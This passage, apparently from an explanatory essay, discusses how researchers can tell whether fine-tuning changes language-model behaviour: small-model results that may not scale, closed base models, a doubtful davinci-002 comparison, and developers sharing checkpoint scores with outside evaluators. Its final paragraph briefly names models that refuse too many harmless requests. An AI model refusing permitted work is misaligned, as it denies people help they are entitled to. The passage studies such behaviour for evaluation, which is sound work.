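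An effect on small twins' multiple-choice answers may not carry over to a large agent working for hours. Repeating an experiment at two or three sizes would at least show whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

The other objection is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base models behind their current products. Outsiders who use a substitute can end up comparing a tuned model with the wrong base model. The pattern that Sorensen and colleagues found had only one exception, a personality questionnaire on which OpenAI's tuned model was closer to people than the supposed base model (0.44 against 0.60). OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and the researchers could not confirm that the replacement they used, davinci-002, was a plain base model. They advise caution with that result.

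Developers have the checkpoints and can publish scores without releasing the weights. Anthropic already does this for its helpful-only models. It also lets outside evaluators test a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. The same arrangement would work for a version trained on placebo data or one that skips a stage of tuning. EleutherAI notes that companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their pretraining methods secret, but a pair of test scores reveals much less than a description of the data.

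Without such cooperation, outsiders can still compare a closed model with a survey or a stated target, or change the prompt while the weights stay the same. These tests can show that a model leans to one side or refuses too many harmless requests. To learn whether tuning caused the problem, outsiders have to run the experiment on open models, and the answer may differ for a closed model trained with a different recipe.
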